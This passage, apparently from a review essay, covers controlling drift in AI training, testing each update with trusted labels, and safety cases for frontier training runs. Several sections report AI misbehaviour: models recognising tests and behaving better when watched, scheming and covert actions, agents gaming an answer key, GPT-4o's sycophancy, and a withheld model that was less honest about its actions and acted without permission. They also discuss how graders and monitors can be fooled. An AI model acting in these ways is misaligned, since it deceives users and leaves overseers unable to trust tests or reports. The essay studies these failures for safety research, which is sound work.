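| Spikes in value-prediction loss | 28 | 435 |

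The new method made the reward much steadier, but by the end the two policies scored almost the same. The large increase in loss spikes shows that the network that predicts rewards became less steady. Maity also changed several components at once and did not test them separately, so the results don't show how much the PID controller contributed. The significance tests treat individual steps as independent observations, although successive steps of one run are closely related.

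All the rewards in the table come from the reward model used for training. The experiment is therefore evidence that a controller can stabilise that model's score, but it does not show whether the true objective improved. Maity acknowledges that resistance to reward hacking is only a hypothesis and calls for direct tests.

### Guardrails that predict failure

Some controllers act after training, while a model is making decisions. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues built a guardrail that checks an AI agent's next action and replaces it if it would lead to danger. Most guardrails only block suspicious outputs, which can itself be dangerous. For example, an agent steering a car towards an obstacle cannot avoid a crash by refusing to answer.

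The designers first define a set of failures, such as a collision or a bank balance below a certain amount. A margin function $\ell(s)$ gives the distance between the current situation $s$ and failure, and is negative once failure has occurred. The guardrail then estimates

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\,\ell(s_t),$$

where $z$ is the agent's internal, or latent, representation of its history. For each possible course of action, the formula finds the moment at which the agent comes closest to failure. It then picks the course whose worst moment is least bad. If $V$ is zero or more, a safe course exists.

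Suppose a shopping agent must keep at least £1,000 in an account that holds £1,200. A £150 purchase would leave £1,050, but if the purchase also starts a £100 subscription that the agent can't cancel, the balance will later fall to £950. The guardrail evaluates an action by its later consequences, so it should reject the purchase and choose a safer action.

In theory this keeps the agent safe whenever a safe course exists, but Pandya and colleagues can only approximate $V$, which they do by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in simulations. They replace the exact equation for $V$, which is not a contraction, with a discounted version that is. This helps learning converge but changes the quantity being learned. In tests on simulated driving, online shopping and advice to drivers, they report better safety and task performance than guardrails that flag and block.

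The controlled quantity here is distance from the listed failures. This distance is closer to the true objective than a KL divergence or a judge's score, because the researchers define it by outcomes such as collisions. But it covers only the failures that designers list, and it works only if the agent's text contains enough information about the world. The guardrail also leaves the training reward unchanged, so it can stop a harmful purchase without correcting the judge whose scores trained the agent to make it.

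### Drift bounds for self-improvement

Several papers from 2026 model drift over longer periods. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), alignment is a number between 0 and 1. Oversight of strength $T$ pushes it up and drift of strength $D$ pushes it down, so that it settles at

$$\frac{T}{T+D}.$$

Without oversight, it decays exponentially to zero. If oversight and drift are equally strong, it settles at 0.5, and reaching 0.9 requires oversight nine times as strong as drift. The equation illustrates why oversight must keep pace with drift, but it assumes that oversight always pushes towards the right target.

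*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) studies agents with different goals in an environment that gives more resources to some goals than to others. Control of strength $\gamma$ pulls the average goal towards the target, while competition for resources pushes it away with a force $Vg$, where $V$ measures the diversity of goals and $g$ the reward for deviating. The two balance when the average goal is $Vg/\gamma$ from the target. Doubling $\gamma$ halves this error, but no finite $\gamma$ removes it, so the paper recommends changing what the environment rewards. For RLAIF, this suggests repairing a judge that rewards the wrong thing before adding more oversight. However, the result depends on the type of control, since integral control could remove the error caused by a constant push if its sensor were accurate.

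Other results concern different kinds of stability. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) analyses how much better AI speeds up AI research, and how long that speedup takes to feed back into AI capability. Its variable is capability, so even a stable loop could produce a model with the wrong values. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives a condition under which a system stays stable while it changes its own controllers, workflow and even objectives. The condition jointly limits delays and rates of change. It is stricter than necessary, so a system that fails it may still be stable.

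Whether repeated revision settles down can also depend more on the model's habits than on its task. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six language models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape their answers. Two Claude models signaled that they were finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs. The values named in the prompts, such as honesty and curiosity, stayed stable even when he extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions, but he analyzed only the text of the prompts, not the models' behavior.

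In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) try to limit drift directly. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model revised its answers to 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness for up to 20 cycles. A Goal Drift Index compared each answer with the model's original one. It weighted differences in meaning at 0.38, changes in the distribution of answers at 0.29, format at 0.21 and vocabulary at 0.12. The process stopped if the index passed 0.44, a threshold the researchers calibrated using human labels of drift.

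The average drift index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three subjects. Quality rose from 0.67 to 0.80 in coding and from 0.69 to 0.81 in mathematics, but only from 0.68 to 0.70 in truthfulness. The truthfulness tasks also produced 170 violations of the researchers' rules, including 91 fabrications, so false statements occurred despite a low drift index.

The index measures change from the first answer, so it is poorly suited to detecting inherited errors. If the first answer is false, correcting it increases the index, while repeating it word for word keeps the index at zero. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors may miss a problem already present in the starting model. Their bound is a stopping rule with a calibrated threshold and does not prove that drift will stay small. They did not run the same loop without the safeguards, so we can't tell how much drift the safeguards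 prevented. The convergence results are also unclear, because the paper's count of 173 converged tasks out of 189 matches the 91.5% it gives in one place but not the 27.5% it gives in another.

The quality gains are easier to explain because the loop had an outside signal. In each cycle, the researchers compared the answer with a reference solution and used that assessment to write the next prompt.

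## Testing each update before accepting it, and safety cases for training runs

Developers can also use outside labels to decide whether to keep an update. They train a new version by any method, test it on fresh examples with trusted labels, and go back to the old version if it fails. The statistics behind this test don't require a theory of the model or its training. They hold even if the judge used to train the new version was badly wrong, because the test doesn't use that judge's scores.

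Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019) built this idea into a family of methods in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They called the methods Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The user defines a quantity $g$ that is above zero when a model behaves unacceptably, and chooses a tolerance $\delta$, such as 5%. If $a(D)$ is the model that an algorithm $a$ produces from data $D$, the algorithm must satisfy

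$$\Pr\big[g(a(D)) \le 0\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

A typical Seldonian algorithm splits the data in two, using one part to choose a candidate model and the other to calculate an upper confidence bound on $g$ for that candidate. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm reports that it found no solution. The equivalent in a training loop is to keep the previous version of the model, which is safe only if that version has passed the same test.

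### How many labels the guarantee costs

A model that fails on a share $p$ of questions has probability $(1-p)^n$ of passing $n$ independent test questions without a failure. A model that fails once in 1,000 answers passes 1,000 questions 37% of the time, but 3,000 questions only 5% of the time. About 3,000 tests without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000. In general, showing with confidence $1-\delta$ that the failure rate is below $p$ takes about $\ln(1/\delta)/p$ tests without a failure.

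A loop of 20 rounds needs stricter tests, because the risks of the separate rounds add up. To keep the total risk at 5%, developers can allow 0.25% per round. Each round must then pass about 6,000 tests without a failure, which makes 120,000 tests in all. The number per round grows slowly with the length of the loop, reaching about 8,300 for a loop of 200 rounds.

These tests also reject many models that meet the standard.

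| True failure rate | Chance of passing 3,000 tests | Chance of passing 6,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 55% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 94% |

A model that is ten times better than required would fail the stricter test almost half the time. Developers can reject fewer good models by asking more questions and allowing a few failures. Allowing up to five failures in 10,500 questions gives the same 95% confidence as allowing none in 3,000. With the longer test, a model that fails once in 2,000 answers passes 57% of the time instead of 22%.

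Lee and colleagues estimated that a human preference label costs 67 cents. At that price, 120,000 labels would cost about $80,000, which a large developer could easily afford. But if a lawyer or an engineer needs ten minutes to judge each answer, the same number of labels would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. The number of labels needed is also inversely proportional to the failure rate, so ruling out a harm that occurs once in a million answers would take about 120 million labels over the 20 rounds.

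Where an answer key exists, developers can save labels by reusing the questions if they learn only whether each version passed. Twenty pass-or-fail results have $2^{20}$ possible combinations, so the developers could end up testing any of about a million models. Dividing the 5% risk among all of them raises the number of questions needed to about 17,000, but developers can use the same questions in every round. Reuse saves no labels if people have to grade the answers, because each version writes new ones. The guarantee fails once someone reads the questions that a version got wrong and trains the next version on similar ones.

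### A gate in commercial use

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a loop that tests every change, although it updates prompts instead of a model's weights. It ran for several months on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. One language model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change to the prompt, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. Ordinary software then has the last word, in that it can reject a change that the Teacher approved but the Teacher can't overrule a rejection. After applying a change $p$ to the prompt $S$, the system keeps it only if

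$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S),$$

where $R$ is the pass rate on the training cases. A separate set of held-out cases triggers a warning if the training pass rate rises while theirs does not.

This rule has no confidence bound, and the test suites contain between 9 and 100 cases. With 95% confidence, a perfect result on 17 cases shows only that the failure rate is below about 16%, and a perfect result on 100 cases shows only that it is below about 3%. Wahi reports that rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one case, which is almost six percentage points on a suite of 17. A small gain may therefore be noise. The rule also compares each version only with the one before it, so small losses can add up, as they do when the reference for a KL limit moves.

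Faulty measurements were a worse problem than sampling error, because a larger sample would only have made the false results look more certain. In an early prototype, the loop was supposed to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, but the optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, and the test software silently recorded a 3 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the gate accepted the broken prompt. In another case, agents that found an answer key reached a 100% pass rate when their true ability was 68%.

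Wahi responded by removing file access from the models that propose changes and adding "canary" cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. The labels remain a weak point. Senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 code repositories in one suite, and a model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that most of that suite therefore measures agreement with another model.

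### What a clean test leaves out

A test measures the failure rate only for the mix of questions it samples. If some kind of question is ten times as common in use as in the test, its failures are ten times as common too, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 could become 1 in 100. Averages also hide failures in small categories. A model that fails on every question of one kind still meets the standard if that kind makes up 1 in 2,000 questions, much as Llama's refusals about former states barely changed its overall figures.

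Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a serious mistake. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 at each step, and the mistakes are independent, the agent makes at least one in 9.5% of 100-step tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and later restored limited access. It concluded that a test should match the length and mix of tasks in real use, which is difficult before anyone has used the model.

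Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training its o3 model to reason about a written rule against deception reduced covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% of tests. But rare serious failures remained, and OpenAI warned that a growing ability to recognise tests might account for part of the improvement. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that testers found GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model, could tell about half the time that it was being tested.

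Suppose a model recognises a share $q$ of its tests and always behaves well on those. Its failure rate in testing is then $(1-q)p$ instead of its real rate $p$. With $q = 0.5$, 3,000 tests without a failure show only that real failures are rarer than 1 in 500, and with $q = 0.9$, only that they are rarer than 1 in 100. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests is enough. The first two bounds hold only if the tests it fails to recognise resemble ordinary use.

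One run passing a test also does not show that another run of the same training recipe would pass. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding only correct solutions. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In the most extreme of eight further tests, ten runs continued from the same state halfway through training ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%. The reward had barely constrained this behaviour. A penalty for moving away from the reference model on failed answers narrowed the spread considerably, though this small model then solved fewer puzzles. Developers therefore have to test the exact version they intend to keep, including for behaviour that the reward does not score.

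### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, after the update had done well in most pre-release tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

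The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the new signal came from people rather than an AI judge. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those to the old one, and the users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

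More users in the A/B test would probably not have helped. Both the test and the new training signal rewarded answers that people liked in the moment, so both could favour flattery. The test provided outside labels, which the model had not produced, but they shared the reward's mistake. OpenAI had also assessed the changes one at a time, and each had looked beneficial. It suspects that combining them made the model too flattering.

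OpenAI promised to start testing for sycophancy before launches and to block a release over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good. These changes close the known gap in testing and give more weight to the vague impressions of testers, who had sensed the fault before anyone could measure it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Tests cover only what someone thought to test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets a much higher standard with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within that world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

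Developers could test an insulin pump controller on 3,000 simulated patients and bound its failure rate for patients like those. A proof could instead cover every combination of body weight, meals and insulin sensitivity within stated ranges, including combinations that were never tested. But if an illness changes how a patient responds to insulin and the world model leaves that out, the proof doesn't apply to that patient.

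The usual objection for general-purpose AI is that nobody can write an adequate model of everything the system affects, including people's beliefs and the behaviour of institutions. Supporters reply that a world model can represent uncertainty and make cautious predictions where little is known, and that narrow uses require much less modelling. This reply is convincing for an insulin pump or a power grid, but less so for a chatbot or an agent with internet access.

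Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes a similar difficulty in safety engineering. Engineers draw a boundary between the system and its environment, then argue that the system is safe under stated operating conditions. They can draw the boundary so narrowly that they miss risks they are responsible for, or so widely that they take on risks they can't control. Long argues that applying this procedure to advanced AI raises unsolved scientific problems. One reason is that an agent that can install software or recruit other agents may change the conditions the safety argument depends on.

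Specifications are hard to write too. "Blood sugar stays above this level" is precise, but "the answer doesn't mislead the user" is not. Supporters can reply that a specification only has to exclude the worst outcomes, not capture everything people value. But a system certified to meet such a specification could still be as sycophantic as GPT-4o.

Direct proofs about a network with billions of parameters are also extremely difficult. A common response is to verify the model's outputs instead of the model itself. If a program comes with a machine-checked proof, it doesn't matter whether a trustworthy system wrote it. A proof checker could even supply the reward in training, and an answer's persuasiveness would not affect that reward. But the policy could still exploit a gap in the specification. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in ascending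 order but doesn't require it to contain the original items, a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument can draw on tests, proofs and operating procedures. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries and were still new to AI in 2024, when *Safety cases for frontier AI* discussed how developers could use them to justify decisions about development as well as release.

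OpenAI began applying the idea to training after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests provided more evidence of alignment. Developers normally test an update after training, but OpenAI required this evidence before the training that would produce the update.

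OpenAI published initial guidelines on 28 September. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

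The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several guidelines that deal with the reward, including reviews of the training data by both AI agents and people, and graders tuned to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. Under the guidelines, developers should also track how often a model recognises tests and set thresholds that block further training. Testing whether a model has crossed such a threshold involves sampling error. Showing that a behaviour occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs in which it never occurs, and each run may last hours for an agent.

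Another OpenAI rule keeps automated graders from seeing the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If a grader rewarded reasoning for looking harmless, the policy could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence. However, a grader that sees only the answer may reward cheating that the reasoning would have revealed.

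The organisational rules set out who can stop a run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several senior leaders should review the safety case, and each should have a veto. The leaders responsible for a run should answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically, which limits how long an error can grow uncorrected. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including as a grader or a source of training data. That record would help when a fault passes from one model to the next, as happened with OpenAI's goblins before the company had found their cause.

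The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or public deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi considers them far better than existing practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count prevented attempts at misbehaviour as incidents. Attempts are more common than successes, so counting them gives a better estimate of a rare risk.

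### Withheld models and outside assessors

By then OpenAI had withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. In a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was less honest about what it had done and pushed ahead without users' permission. In 2025, by contrast, the company had overridden its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

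OpenAI hopes to run further reinforcement learning on the same base model. This is reasonable, but every new attempt is another chance for a model to pass by luck, especially if honesty varies between runs as much as it did in Feng and colleagues' experiment. A developer who trains until some version passes needs to count the failed attempts when calculating confidence, just as with the rounds of a loop.

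In a separate incident on 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access. In response, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its strongest models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases.

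Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases should set the pace of AI development. He mainly objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under pressure to let work continue, and a company could win their approval without changing what it does. He also argues that blocking only dangerous deployments acts too late and ignores other risks, such as the theft of a model before release.

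OpenAI's guidelines partly address the point about timing, because they apply during training, but they don't address the main objection. A safety case for a weak model can rest on the model's inability to do much harm, but for a strong model it has to rest on the model's behaviour or the developer's controls, and the tests of both have the limits described here. Westover would rather restrict AI development now and build a science of risk assessment in the meantime. He also lists the opposite danger among his objections, that safety cases could halt development for too long.

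Outside assessors might reduce the pressure on reviewers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests find no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
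- Its reasoning would reveal an attempt.

With an AI judge, the first claim requires evidence about what the judge rewarded, so a good score on the finished model can't establish it. The third claim depends on the fourth, because an attempt that nobody could detect would not appear in the record.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research and three other organisations to assess such questions alongside its own safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

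### How much of the checking people still do

AI systems already do much of the work behind these safeguards. OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to attack its own containment, and it recommends using agents to clean training data. Help Net Security describes a monitoring system in which classifiers inspect every token a model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. Likely violations go to people on the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon.

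People therefore still make decisions such as vetoes and pauses, while AI systems increasingly produce the evidence for them. If an AI grader also labels the tests for accepting an update, the guarantee covers only failures the grader can detect. People can restore part of the guarantee by measuring how many known failures the grader catches. If it catches all of 72 failures that people have confirmed, it very probably catches at least 95% of failures like them. If the grader then finds no failures in about 3,900 answers, real failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence overall. This approach uses 72 human-confirmed failures instead of 3,000 human labels.

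The saving depends on the 72 failures being like those the grader needs to catch. They should therefore come from the latest policy, and people should find them without help from a similar model, because AI judges often share blind spots. But if the policy fails only once in 1,000 answers, people would have to read about 72,000 answers to find 72 failures. Developers are more likely to use failures they have planted or saved from older models, and the grader's record on those may be a poor guide to how well it catches the failures that remain after training.
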